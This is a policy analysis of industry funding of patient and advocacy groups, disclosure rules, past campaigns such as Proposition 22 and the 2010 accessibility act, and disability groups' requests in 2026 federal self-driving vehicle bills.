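In the largest of the four studies, 110 (75 per cent) of the 147 patient groups that opposed a plan to reduce certain drug costs in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, had taken industry money. That figure can easily mislead, because roughly two thirds of all American patient groups take industry money, and the study had no comparison with groups that supported the plan or stayed out of the debate. Fabbri and colleagues rated the evidence on groups' positions as very low quality overall, although they concluded that funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests.

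The clearest null result comes from Canada, where public bodies ask patient groups for their views before recommending which drugs the government should pay for. Lexchin (2019), in *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views*, examined 268 submissions. He and a second doctor classed each group's statements as positive, neutral or negative without knowing who had funded the group. Submissions were positive in 88 per cent of cases where the group had money from the drug's maker, and in all cases where it had money only from other companies. Of the 23 submissions from groups with no industry money, 22 were positive. The differences were not statistically significant.

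This result doesn't rule out an effect from the money. Only 23 submissions came from groups free of industry funding, and patients who write in about a new drug for their illness mostly want it, which leaves little room for money to make a difference. The result does suggest that patient groups would often support new drugs without being paid to, which fits what blind riders say about robotaxis.

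A 2019 systematic review, *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, found that financial ties were associated with more favourable positions among people who spoke publicly at drug approval meetings. For patient organisations, the effect on their views "remains unclear".

### Do companies fund groups that already agree?

Funded groups could be friendlier to companies simply because companies have little reason to fund groups that oppose them. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* states that drug companies are more likely to fund patient groups whose priorities match the companies' own priorities and products.

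Most of the patient group studies cannot show whether funding changed a group's position, because they compare funded and unfunded groups at a single moment. A group that changed its mind after a grant looks the same as one that had held its position for twenty years. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The comments study does better because it follows the same company and nonprofit over time, which rules out steady agreement between them as the explanation. But a company could still watch for the one rule on which it and a nonprofit happen to agree, and send a grant that year. Bertrand and colleagues tried to address this by comparing similar companies and similar nonprofits that commented to the same agency. The wording was still closer after a grant, but by only 3 per cent of a standard deviation, and the result was again significant only at the 10 per cent level. They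 argue that such precise targeting is less plausible than some influence from the grants. That may be right, but Washington lobbyists follow agencies daily and are paid to spot these opportunities.

Individual cases can settle questions that statistics leave open, because some groups' positions are on record from before and after they received company money. Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several places, received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009, and dropped the campaign in 2010. The Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, took $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the conference filed comments with state regulators that repeated the utility's lobbying materials word for word, and the regulators cited those comments when they cut the state's energy efficiency goals by 90 per cent. The conference's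 director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utility's position.

Groups do therefore sometimes change or borrow their positions for money. The cases don't show how often this happens, because journalists and campaigners publicise the worst ones. Companies probably more often fund groups that already agree with them, if only because that is easier for everyone involved. As the example of the five groups showed, a company that pays honest allies to speak can mislead a lawmaker about as badly as one that buys an opinion, if she doesn't know about the payment.

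### Why groups take the money

The simplest defence of company funding is that groups need money from somewhere. Canada's federal government cut its funding of patient groups in the mid-1990s, and many turned to drug companies. Critics accept this point. Transparency International's *UK’s NICE must improve its approach to conflicts of interest* calls for stricter disclosure but concedes that groups often take commercial funding because they lack alternatives. If a group refuses company money and closes, its members lose their only voice in the debate, while the company can still lobby.

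Groups also say the amounts are too small to sway them. According to the 2026 review *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, most patient organisations do not depend on industry money, although a few in the UK rely on it heavily. Jeremy Taylor, then head of National Voices, a coalition of English health charities, said that drug company payments made up a minority of its income and that it published the details.

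The Alzheimer's Association could make this argument too. In October 2020 it wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in support of the drug aducanumab. According to *A review of public comments*, it had received at least $1.4 million from the drug's makers, Biogen and Eisai, since the 2018 fiscal year, and did not mention this in the letter. The association denied any undue influence, which is believable because it reported more than $432 million in revenue in 2023. But if the money was too small to influence it, the association had little reason not to disclose it.

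Many groups have adopted safeguards. The National Health Council, an American association of patient organisations, has voluntary standards that include openness about funding, and the Crohn's & Colitis Foundation set up an ethics committee to decide how much sponsors may be involved. In a reply to both in The BMJ, Fabbri and her co-reviewers welcomed these safeguards but noted that most such codes do not bar company employees from a group's board. A board member can shape a group's priorities before it drafts any letter to government, so an ethics committee that examines each grant may miss the more important influence.

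### What US law makes nonprofits disclose

American law does not require a nonprofit to tell lawmakers who funds it, so a lawmaker may not know when to discount an endorsement because of company money. Charities can keep their donors' names from the public, and since 2020 trade associations and advocacy groups that are not charities have not had to give most donors' names even to the Internal Revenue Service. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state a list of their major donors. Secrecy can protect donors to unpopular causes from harassment, the same concern that led the court to stop Alabama from demanding the NAACP's membership lists in 1958.

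Disclosure gaps are just as wide when groups speak to government. Organisations that comment on a federal rule need not name their donors. House rules require outside witnesses at hearings to disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not company donations. Companies that lobby must also report some gifts connected to members of Congress, such as donations to a charity that a member established, but their reporting is patchy. Bertrand and colleagues cite a housing trust that Senator Patty Murray helped to set up. The foundations of three large banks gave to it, but only one of the banks reported the gifts to the Senate.

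Company foundations seldom publish their grant lists in time for a vote. Drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors in Open Payments, a federal database. In a 2017 editorial that MDedge summarised, the researchers Ray Moynihan and Lisa Bero urged the government to include payments to patient groups too.

Officials can miss conflicts of interest even when they ask about them. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that had drug company funding that year. At 11 per cent, the group had money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. Representatives often did not mention these groups at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure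 form covers such ties under the heading "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form, and its instructions don't mention organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

In England, too, groups advising the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service often had financial interests in those treatments. Decision makers knew about less than a quarter of these interests, according to London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Financial interests of patient organisations involved in assessing NHS treatments revealed*.

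Groups disclose company funding much more often when an agency asks about it directly. Fabbri and colleagues compared two American consultations and found that 20 of 22 industry-funded speakers disclosed the funding at FDA meetings, while none of nine funded groups disclosed it in written comments on the opioid guidelines. They attributed the difference to the agencies' disclosure policies. Canada's drug reviewers will not consider a patient group's views without a conflict-of-interest statement, and 87 per cent of the submissions that Lexchin collected declared a conflict.

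Congressional committees could ask the same question of every group that testifies or signs a letter, but the answer would not tell them how much to discount an endorsement. If the group in the opening example took the company's money but kept its old standards, its endorsement would still justify an estimate of 80 per cent. A lawmaker who learned of the funding and assumed the worst would estimate only 60 per cent and undervalue an honest endorsement. She could judge better by also checking the group's past positions, especially on bills where it opposed a funder.

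## What do earlier campaigns with known outcomes show?

Three American campaigns are old enough that we can compare what their supporters promised with what people got. In 2020, app companies and civic groups persuaded Californians to vote for a measure that kept the companies' drivers from being classified as employees. Opioid makers funded pain patients' groups while officials debated limits on prescribing. Disability organisations bargained with the communications industry over a 2010 law on accessible technology and won requirements that companies must still meet.

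### Proposition 22

In 2019 California passed AB 5, a law that treats workers as employees unless the company can meet certain legal tests. Uber and Lyft refused to reclassify their drivers. The state sued them in May 2020, and when a court gave them ten days to comply that August, they threatened to leave California, according to Capital & Main. They won a reprieve on appeal. Meanwhile they and other app companies were asking voters to pass Proposition 22, which would exempt drivers from AB 5 and give them a smaller package of benefits. If the measure failed, the companies would almost certainly have to treat drivers as employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 22* (2020), so the measure was permissive by comparison.

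The campaign made several access and public interest arguments. Yes on 22, the campaign committee, publicised a letter in which civil rights groups, including the California NAACP, said that app work was easy to get and that lower-income families needed it during the pandemic. Sabrina Schroeder, a rider from Glendale, said that disabled people relied on the apps and that more drivers kept rides affordable. In *An Open Letter to Californians*, Helen Witty of Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), whose daughter died when an impaired driver hit her, argued that the rides kept drunk drivers off the road.

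These needs were real, but the riders and MADD relied on a forecast that the service would shrink or disappear if drivers became employees. Nobody can now test that forecast, because 58.6 per cent of voters approved the measure.

By mid-October the main committee for Proposition 22 had raised $188.9 million, against $15.9 million for its opponents, according to the California Secretary of State (2020). By early October the campaign had paid $85,000 to a political consulting firm run by Alice Huffman, the president of the California NAACP, according to Sludge's *How Uber and Lyft Are Buying Labor Laws* (2020). Huffman endorsed the measure, appeared in the campaign's advertisements and wrote articles supporting it for Black newspapers. Her firm had received more than $1.2 million in total from ballot campaigns that she or her organisation endorsed that year, according to KQED's *California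 NAACP President Aids Corporate Prop Campaigns*. The arrangement was legal, though the official voter guide listed her NAACP title but not the payments. The payments do not prove that she would otherwise have opposed the measure. Nine local NAACP chapters also endorsed it, according to the Rose Institute's *Proposition 22* (2020), though her support as state president may have influenced them.

The measure guaranteed drivers 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for time spent on a job. Suppose a driver has the app open for 40 hours in a week and spends 25 of them fetching or carrying passengers. At California's 2024 minimum wage of $16, the guarantee comes to $19.20 for each of those 25 hours, or $480. Over all 40 hours, that is $12 an hour, less than the minimum wage. The companies also had to contribute to mileage costs, insure drivers against injuries at work and pay a health insurance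 stipend to those who averaged at least 15 hours of driving a week and bought their own insurance. Drivers on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes, therefore got no stipend unless they gave up that coverage.

These benefits were compulsory, but no state agency took responsibility for enforcing them. The Markup's *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law* (2024) reports that workers filed 54 claims under the measure, of which at least 32 were unresolved. One claimant, Laura Robinson, waited months for a hearing against a small delivery app, which then settled and paid her. The state's labour department told her it would take no more cases like hers. After the California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024, the department had concluded that it could not help people who were not employees. Lawyers for Uber and Lyft had already made that argument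 when they asked the state to dismiss claims. The attorney general can sue companies that break the law systematically but does not decide individual complaints. The measure was meant to change drivers' legal status, and that change also left them without the agency that would normally have enforced their benefits.

Estimates of what drivers gained differ widely. The companies said workers now made more than $30 an hour. The UC Berkeley Labor Center estimated that ride-hailing drivers earned an average of $7.12 an hour after expenses, or $9.09 with tips. The cost of running a car explains part of the gap, and any hourly figure depends heavily on whether waiting counts as work. Lyft said 85 per cent of its California drivers had received at least one top-up under the earnings guarantee. Fewer used the health stipend. DoorDash said 11 per cent of eligible couriers claimed it in late 2023, but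 that 80 per cent of its workers had insurance from another source. Some drivers did better. KQED's *Court Upholds Prop 22 in Big Win for Gig Firms* reports that Jose Pineda, a DoorDash driver whom the industry coalition had put forward, said his hourly pay had risen by a few dollars before costs and he received about $75 towards insurance every two weeks.

Drivers have since gained some bargaining power through the courts and the legislature. An appeals court struck out a clause that would have made it very hard for legislators to grant them collective bargaining, according to Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)*. In 2025 legislators passed a bill that let drivers unionise, as part of a deal with the companies that also reduced the insurance they had to provide, as Leathley reported in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (2026). The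 state certified the union in September 2026. A month later Lyft agreed to pay $272 million to settle claims covering 2016 to 2020, when its drivers would have counted as employees, according to LAist's *Lyft to pay $272 million in record-breaking settlement over drivers’ compensation* (2026). The settlement is a compromise and covers only one company, but it suggests that the employee status drivers lost under Proposition 22 was worth a lot of money.

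### Opioid makers and pain patients

People with chronic pain had good reason to worry about limits on opioids, because some of them had found nothing else that worked. Drug companies wanted fewer limits for commercial reasons. In February 2018 Claire McCaskill, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, published an investigation into the companies' payments to patients' groups. Five manufacturers, including Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, had paid more than $10 million to advocacy groups and doctors tied to them, according to Reuters' *Opioid makers paid millions to advocacy groups*.

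Opioid makers gave about $10 million to 14 advocacy groups and their affiliated doctors between 2012 and 2017, according to The Evening Sun's *Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic* (2018). Split evenly, that would be about $120,000 a year for each group, which is little to a drug company but can pay for a lobbyist at a small nonprofit.

The alliance had no bill of its own. Groups that took the money issued guidance promoting opioids for chronic pain and lobbied against laws meant to curb their use, so success often meant that no law passed. Such campaigns are harder to trace than a ballot measure because there is no text to compare with the promises.

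McCaskill's report concluded only that the groups may have played a role in an epidemic that killed 42,000 Americans in 2016, a count that also includes deaths from heroin and illegally made fentanyl. Some manufacturers replied that they had set no conditions on the money and had not made groups advocate for their drugs. That could be true if the groups already agreed with the companies. The investigation left out some of the largest and most politically active manufacturers, so the full amount given to the groups was probably higher. It was also not bipartisan. Two senators from different parties had begun a similar inquiry in 2012, but it was later shelved.

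Pain patients still needed treatment after drug companies' funding of advocacy groups came to light. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published opioid prescribing guidelines in 2016, and some doctors and insurers applied the dose thresholds so rigidly that they cut patients off from medicine they had taken for years. The agency revised the guidelines in 2022, partly for this reason. The groups that took the companies' money had been right about one danger of strict limits, though they also helped play down the dangers of the drugs.

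### The 2010 accessibility act

In the 2000s, television was moving online and telephones were becoming small computers, and neither change was designed with disabled people in mind. Deaf viewers could read captions on a television programme but often not when the same programme was online. In 2002, courts threw out federal rules on video description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen. An older law required accessible telephones only where this was "readily achievable", meaning possible without much difficulty or expense.

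Disability organisations formed the Coalition of Organizations for Accessible Technology in 2007 to change this. The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD) helped to lead the coalition, which grew to more than 310 affiliates. The Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act followed in 2010. In *21st Century Communications and Video Accessibility Legislation Passes*, AAPD credited five years of cooperative work by nonprofits, industry and government.

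The industry did not start out as an ally. The Consumer Electronics Association, a trade body, was one of the toughest critics of the original bill. It changed its position after the House Energy and Commerce Committee rewrote the text, according to Next TV's *House Energy & Commerce OKs Communications Disability Access Bill*. The companies won several concessions:

- They would have to provide access where it was "achievable", meaning with reasonable effort or expense. The original bill had excused them only from an "undue burden", which is harder to prove.
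- A manufacturer would not have to make every device accessible to people with every disability, and could rely on add-on software or equipment.
- Online captions would be compulsory only for programmes that had captions on television. Video made for the web would get a study instead.
- Live programmes would need no video description, and smartphone makers would have three years to make their browsers accessible.

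The groups still got most of what they had asked for, including captions for television programmes online, accessible mobile browsers and the return of video description. The act also required the industry to pay $10 million a year towards communications equipment for deaf-blind people, so no sponsor could withdraw that money after a disagreement. AAPD's announcement mentions no company funding for the coalition. That November the head of the wireless industry's trade body spoke at a celebration on Capitol Hill alongside the president of the National Association of the Deaf (2010).

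The act was stricter than the law it built on. It was permissive only compared with the bill the coalition had first backed, which is a large part of why the industry could support it.

Customers can enforce the act without hiring a lawyer. Someone who cannot use a phone service first asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to help settle the problem with the company. If they have not settled it after 30 days, the customer can file a complaint, which the FCC must investigate and rule on within 180 days. The FCC can order the company to fix the service or the next generation of the equipment. Companies must also keep records of how they consulted disabled people and certify each year that they keep these records.

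The results by 2026 were good but incomplete, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Tentative Findings* (2026). The FCC found that access was still improving, but that expensive smartphones tended to be far more accessible than basic phones and blind people often could not read documents shared in video calls. Customers made 40 valid requests for help in 2024 and 2025, and the FCC's staff settled 39, though 11 of the 40 took more than 180 days. So few requests could mean that companies mostly comply or that few people know about the process. The findings rest largely on comments from eight parties, mostly trade bodies and disability groups, rather than on product tests.

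The FCC also tentatively found that the act's record-keeping and enforcement rules had not affected the development of new technology. It gave little evidence, but companies would have had good reason to complain if the rules were slowing them down. The wireless trade body instead praised the act's "flexible directives".

### Access washing and the reply to it

Some disabled writers object to campaigns that use access to win support for other aims. The disability justice organiser Stacey Milbern, in *Notes on “Access Washing”*, defined the practice as using accessibility to justify harm to poor and working-class people and communities of colour. Her examples included cities that clear homeless people off the pavement to make room for wheelchairs, and officials who cite the ADA as a reason to close polling places. Many of the people harmed in these cases are disabled themselves. Milbern tested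 such claims by asking "Access for whom?" Her term has spread, and *activating access* (2025), teaching material from Toronto, also applies it to the privatisation of streets.

Milbern wrote before the vote on Proposition 22 and did not discuss it, but her question fits the campaign well. Schroeder argued that more drivers kept rides affordable for disabled people. Those rides depended partly on drivers going without the benefits they would have had as employees, and drivers can be disabled or poor too.

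Disabled supporters of a campaign can reply that this criticism treats them as dupes. Yes on 22 quoted both Louis Herrera, a blind rider from the San Fernando Valley, and a chef who wanted deliveries to continue. Few people would say the campaign tricked the chef. If critics assume it tricked Herrera, who knew better than most voters how hard it is to be without a ride, they deny him the ordinary right to judge his own interests.

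Milbern's essay does not make that assumption, since she wrote that she was criticising movements that treat disability as a separate issue, not the individuals in them. Her argument and the supporters' reply are compatible because they are about different things. Herrera could speak with authority about how much he needed the service, but he had no special knowledge of what drivers earned or whether the apps would have closed. Lawmakers can fully accept a disabled witness's account of her own life and still ask for other evidence about the bill.

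### Six tests for an alliance

These campaigns suggest six questions to ask about any alliance. People can ask most of them before a vote, but the last may take years to answer.

1. Did the text include an enforceable duty that the group asked for? The 2010 act did, and the FCC still has to act on complaints under it. Under Proposition 22 the main benefit to disabled riders and to MADD was that the rides would continue, which no clause required. This test can miss the question of who enforces a duty. Proposition 22 did oblige companies to pay drivers, and at one point the state had failed for two years to publish the inflation-adjusted mileage rates that the companies were supposed to pay. It did so only after two drivers pestered the treasurer's office.

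2. Did the group hold the position before the money? The disability coalition had worked since 2007 for duties that companies resisted, so nobody could plausibly say that the companies had bought its views. It is important to ask about the specific position. MADD opposed drunk driving decades before ride apps existed, but that did not commit it to any view on how the companies should classify drivers. The opioid case shows two limits of this test. McCaskill's figures begin in 2012 and cannot show what the groups believed earlier. And a group that always held its position may still owe its loud voice to a sponsor, as the earlier example of the five groups showed.

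3. Was the funding disclosed? Huffman's case shows why it matters where the disclosure appears. Reporters could find the payments, but a voter reading the official guide saw only a civil rights leader. Even a prominent disclosure can mislead, because readers may trust a group too much for being open about a large grant.

4. Do all the people named in the argument agree? Yes on 22 said that drivers wanted to remain contractors by a margin of four to one. Soon after the vote, four drivers joined a union in suing to overturn the measure. Perfect agreement is impossible in any large group, and four plaintiffs cannot disprove a majority. But a headcount can also mislead, since someone who drives for a few hours at weekends has much less at stake than someone who lives on the income. The test is also blind to people whom the argument never mentions. Pain patients' groups spoke for people who needed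 opioids, and few people who had become addicted to them were in a position to answer.

5. Did the group object when its ask was dropped? Disability groups accepted the concessions of 2010 but did not stop asking. In comments on the FCC's findings, the American Council of the Blind (2026) and other organisations pressed it to state expressly that barriers persist, and a bill now before the U.S. Congress would add sections on video conferencing and emerging technology. By contrast, The Markup's long account of the failures under Proposition 22 quotes drivers and a union lawyer but none of the civic groups that endorsed the measure. That is weak evidence, since reporters may not have asked them. The test can also be unfair to a group that bargains well. AAPD's announcement in 2010 celebrated the act without listing what the coalition had given up, which is normal after a deal. Groups often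 make their objections in private, where they may do more good.

6. Was the need later met? For television captions online, the answer is mostly yes. For drivers' pay and health insurance, it is yes for some drivers and no for many others. Even a clear yes does not show that the law was responsible. Apple had added a screen reader, VoiceOver, to the iPhone in 2009, a year before the accessibility act, so some phones would have become accessible without it. The act matters most for companies that would not have followed Apple's example. The opposite mistake is also possible. Pain patients suffered after officials adopted limits on opioids, but that does not mean the earlier, looser rules had served them well.

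## What did disability groups ask for in the federal self-driving bills, and what did they get?

Disability groups have been sending Congress detailed requests about self-driving cars since at least 2019, and most recently they included draft legislation. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on self-driving cars. The industry-backed House bill contained almost nothing the groups had asked for, and a second bill's provision for wheelchair users was a study.

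### The bills of 2017 and 2018

The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. The bill would have raised the number of vehicles that federal regulators may exempt from safety standards, in steps, from 2,500 to 100,000 per manufacturer a year. It would also have barred states from setting their own rules on the design and performance of self-driving cars. For disabled people, it offered an advisory council on their access to the vehicles. The Senate's version, the AV START Act, would also have barred states from discriminating on the basis of disability when issuing licences for driverless cars. The National Federation of the Blind was among the disability groups that supported federal legislation.

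The Senate Commerce Committee approved AV START in October 2017, but the full Senate never voted on it. Several Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, objected that the bill would block state safety rules even if federal ones never appeared. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, opposed exempting so many cars. Opposition hardened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Some Democrats also wanted to limit forced arbitration, in which customers who accept a company's terms give up their right to go to court. Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to a spending package in December 2018. The dispute was mainly about safety and lawsuits, so endorsements from disability groups did little to resolve it.

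### What dropped out after 2023

Two House members circulated new drafts in 2023. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, revived the SELF DRIVE name, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, wrote a separate framework. On 23 December 2025 the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2025) sent the leaders of the House and Senate committees a letter about both drafts, signed by 20 organisations. It asked Congress to keep the drafts' ban on discriminatory licensing and their advisory council that would include disabled people. Latta's draft had also included accessibility in the safety assessments that manufacturers would write.

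The letter was more cautious about exemptions. Both drafts would have let regulators exempt a vehicle from safety standards because it would give disabled people access to transport, "including non-visual access for individuals who are blind or visually impaired". Under that wording, a company might have qualified by adding spoken directions to a car that no power wheelchair user could enter. Latta's draft allowed each manufacturer up to 100,000 exempt vehicles a year and Dingell's up to 80,000. The Consortium wanted the exemption only for vehicles accessible to people with every kind of disability, including those who stay in their wheelchairs, so companies would have had to solve the expensive problem of wheelchair access before getting it.

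Latta introduced his new bill, H.R. 7390, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 5 February 2026. It mentions accessibility once, in a statement of purpose. It dropped the licence ban, the advisory council, the access requirement in the safety assessments and the exemption for accessible vehicles. The licence ban is the most surprising omission, since it would have cost companies nothing. One possible reason is that a separate bill containing the ban had gone to the House transportation committee, while Latta's bill went mainly to Energy and Commerce. Committees often leave out provisions that another committee might claim.

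### Two letters in four weeks

On 12 January 2026, before Latta introduced the bill, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Energy and Commerce Committee in support of a discussion draft. The first signatory was United for Autonomy, an industry-led coalition. Most of the others were trade or business groups, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association, but three were disability groups: the American Council of the Blind, the National Federation of the Blind and United Spinal Association.

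The signatories wrote that self-driving technology was a chance to build vehicles that wheelchair users and blind people could use, and that federal rules had to keep up. But when they listed what the bill would do, they named safety rulemakings, cybersecurity requirements and new standards for vehicles without human drivers, and no provision on access. They also expected revisions, so none of them had endorsed a final text.

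Two of the three disability groups, the American Council of the Blind and United Spinal, had already asked for much more. They signed the Consortium's letter in December, the industry letter three weeks later in January, and another Consortium letter on 9 February. A group can consistently want a federal law, support a draft to keep it moving and press for changes. The risk is that companies can quote the January letter without mentioning the other two, and a busy member of Congress may see only that one.

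In February, the day before the subcommittee was due to mark up H.R. 7390, the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026) wrote to the subcommittee's leaders that "Access and safety for disabled passengers is not addressed" in the bill. The letter's 19 signatories asked for a licence ban, rules on wheelchair access and accessible controls, detection of disabled pedestrians, a ban on discrimination by ride companies, and limits on forced arbitration. They attached draft text, as they had in December, so the committee's leaders had already had wording to work from for seven weeks.

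AAPD did not sign the January letter but did sign the February one, which asked Congress to put legal duties on companies like AAPD's sponsors Uber, Waymo and Zoox. It was one of 19 signatories, which is safer than campaigning alone, but its signature is still evidence that sponsorship had not secured its support for the bill. The National Council on Independent Living, which had praised Waymo's expansion to Washington, also signed only the February letter.

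The subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which listed 11 cosponsors, all Republicans. Dingell, who had joined Latta in announcing the discussion draft, was not among them. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and carmakers had pushed for the bill against resistance from unions. Because the margin was one vote and opponents had several different objections, it is impossible to say how much the Consortium's letter mattered.

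### What H.R. 7390 would loosen

H.R. 7390 would change the rules on manual controls, proof of safety and what states may do, though some of its provisions add duties.

The bill most clearly loosens the rules on manual controls. Many federal safety standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals usually needs an exemption. Under the bill, regulators could no longer require controls that serve only a human driver in a vehicle designed to drive itself at all times. The manufacturer would have to give passengers a way to make the car stop safely and let them out. This could matter a great deal to disabled passengers, who may be travelling without anyone to help. But the bill does not require a stop control that a blind passenger can find by touch or that someone in a wheelchair can reach, so as written, a touchscreen icon might be enough.

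The second change is the safety case, a document in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its driving system will not create an unreasonable risk. It would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, how the company looked for hazards, and the criteria it used to judge the results acceptable. A manufacturer could not sell the system without a safety case, but it would not need anyone's approval. The Transportation Department could ask to see the document.

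American carmakers already certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. An ordinary standard sets a test, such as a stopping distance, that regulators can repeat on a car they have bought. A safety case instead relies on the company's own criteria, at least until regulators write more specific ones. The bill gives the department until 30 September 2027 to issue a rule requiring safety cases, and if it misses the deadline, it must explain why in a report to Congress. But the bill would add a duty for self-driving cars that keep their steering wheels and meet the usual standards, because federal law does not now require a safety case for them. Companies could face civil penalties for ignoring that duty.

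The bill would also block some state and local laws. Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state or city could prohibit "in whole or in part" the sale of its self-driving vehicles or their introduction into commerce. States also could not require manufacturers to report crashes to them, but they could get information from a new federal database. The bill lists laws that would remain in force, including those on traffic, vehicle registration, insurance, congestion and general consumer protection. People could still sue at common law, for example for negligence.

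Civil rights and accessibility laws are missing from that list. If a city required a tenth of all robotaxis to be wheelchair-accessible, a company that both makes the driving system and runs the service could argue that the city had prohibited its other vehicles "in part". The city could reply that it was regulating a taxi service, not the sale of cars. The city's argument looks stronger to a lay reader, but the city might have to win in court, and a small city might not try. In December the Consortium warned that the broader preemption in the 2023 drafts could unintentionally block local access rules. The 2026 wording is narrower, but adding civil rights and accessibility laws to the list would have taken only a few words and removed most of the remaining doubt.

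Other provisions had both benefits and drawbacks for disability groups. The Transportation Department could let companies carry limited numbers of paying passengers while testing vehicles that do not meet federal standards. Companies would have to report serious crashes to the new database and, for five years, their quarterly mileage. Those reports would replace an existing federal reporting order for self-driving vehicles. The database would record whether a crash involved a pedestrian or another person outside a car, but it would omit two details the Consortium had asked for: whether the crash injured a disabled passenger and whether it damaged a wheelchair.

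### The asks and the text

Two other House bills matter for the comparison. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, introduced the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7389), a broad vehicle safety bill, on the same day as Latta's bill. In May, the committee took up a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026). The *Autonomous Vehicle Accessibility Act* (H.R. 4419) is a short bill from July 2025 by Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, and Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who lost both legs in Afghanistan.

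| Ask | H.R. 7390 (SELF DRIVE Act), as introduced | H.R. 7389 (Motor Vehicle Modernization Act), May version | H.R. 4419 (AV Accessibility Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on licence discrimination | No | No | Yes |
| Federal rules on ramps and wheelchair securement | No | A study of automated securement | No |
| Controls that people with sensory, cognitive and physical disabilities can use | No; a passenger must be able to stop the car and get out | No | No |
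| Detection of disabled pedestrians | Partly; safety cases must cover people in wheelchairs but not service animals | Braking rule for cyclists and motorcyclists; regulators only consider pedestrians | No |
| Duty on ride providers not to discriminate | No | No | No |
| Limits on forced arbitration | No | No | No |

Securement means fastening a wheelchair so that it does not move in a crash. The driver of an accessible taxi does this with straps, but a robotaxi has no driver, so a passenger travelling alone needs an automatic device. H.R. 7389 would require the federal road safety agency to study whether carmakers could build such devices into vehicles and to report within three years, or by early 2030 if the bill became law in early 2027. The bill would not require anyone to act on the findings. The Consortium supported the study but told the subcommittee that research alone would not let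 wheelchair users travel independently.

The same bill is much firmer elsewhere. For example, it would require cars with electronic door latches to have a mechanical release inside, under a rule that regulators must issue within three years and manufacturers must meet within three more. The committee could have written the securement section the same way, but that section sets no date for a rule. The best defence of the difference is that regulators already understand door handles, whereas a bad standard for a new restraint could injure the people it is meant to help. But that is a reason to set a later deadline, not to leave it out.

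The groups' position on detecting pedestrians and wheelchair users worsened between February and May. They had endorsed a separate proposal, named after Magnus White, a teenage cyclist killed in Colorado, which they understood to cover both. The version folded into H.R. 7389 would require automatic brakes to respond to cyclists and motorcyclists, but regulators would only "consider" whether the same work could help pedestrians. A federal braking rule from 2024 already covers pedestrians, which may be why the committee left them out. But that rule doesn't guarantee that braking systems will recognise someone in a wheelchair, whose outline and movement differ from those of a person walking.

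H.R. 7390 does better here than the Consortium's letter suggests. Its definition of vulnerable road users includes an "individual in a wheelchair", and a driving system must be able to detect and respond appropriately to any such user it is likely to meet. The safety case must explain how the system does this. However, the relevant clause mistakenly refers to the abilities "listed in paragraph (5)", which is about a report to Congress, when the list is in paragraph (4). The mistake would be easy to correct, but it affects the provision in the bill that would do most to protect disabled people.

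The proposed ban on discrimination would have changed the most, because the Americans with Disabilities Act does not require sedans to be accessible. Under the Consortium's proposal, discrimination could include failing to offer wheelchair-accessible options or giving disabled passengers slower service than others get. Robotaxi companies would probably have had to buy different vehicles. The ban may have met the most resistance for that reason, and none of the three bills addressed it.

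The request on forced arbitration is less visible but affects all the others. H.R. 7390 preserves common law claims but does not address where people can bring them. Dingell's 2023 framework would have banned forced arbitration over the use of self-driving vehicles. The Consortium supported the ban but wanted Congress to include remedies under civil rights laws, so that a passenger refused a ride because of a guide dog would have the same right to go to court as one hurt in a crash.

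### Why a blind people's group could ask for less

The National Federation of the Blind signed the January letter but not the Consortium's letters. Its main concern in this legislation has been the licence ban. The wider coalition wants the ban too, but it also represents people who could not use most of the cars even if every state allowed them to.

Blind people can already use Waymo's ordinary cars, so the greater danger for them is a state law that requires a licensed driver on board. Such a law could make even a well-designed driverless car useless to them. The ban therefore protects against the worst outcome, and the Federation gives up little to get it.

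The ban is also the only request in the table that would bind governments rather than companies. A state that required a licensed person in every car would shut out blind passengers and destroy the robotaxi business, so the Federation and the companies both want the ban, and neither has to give anything up for it. The wheelchair groups want the companies to spend money, so their alliance with the industry is much harder to maintain. A group's position does not depend only on the kind of disability it represents. The American Council of the Blind, like the Federation, is an organisation of blind people, but it signed for the whole list.

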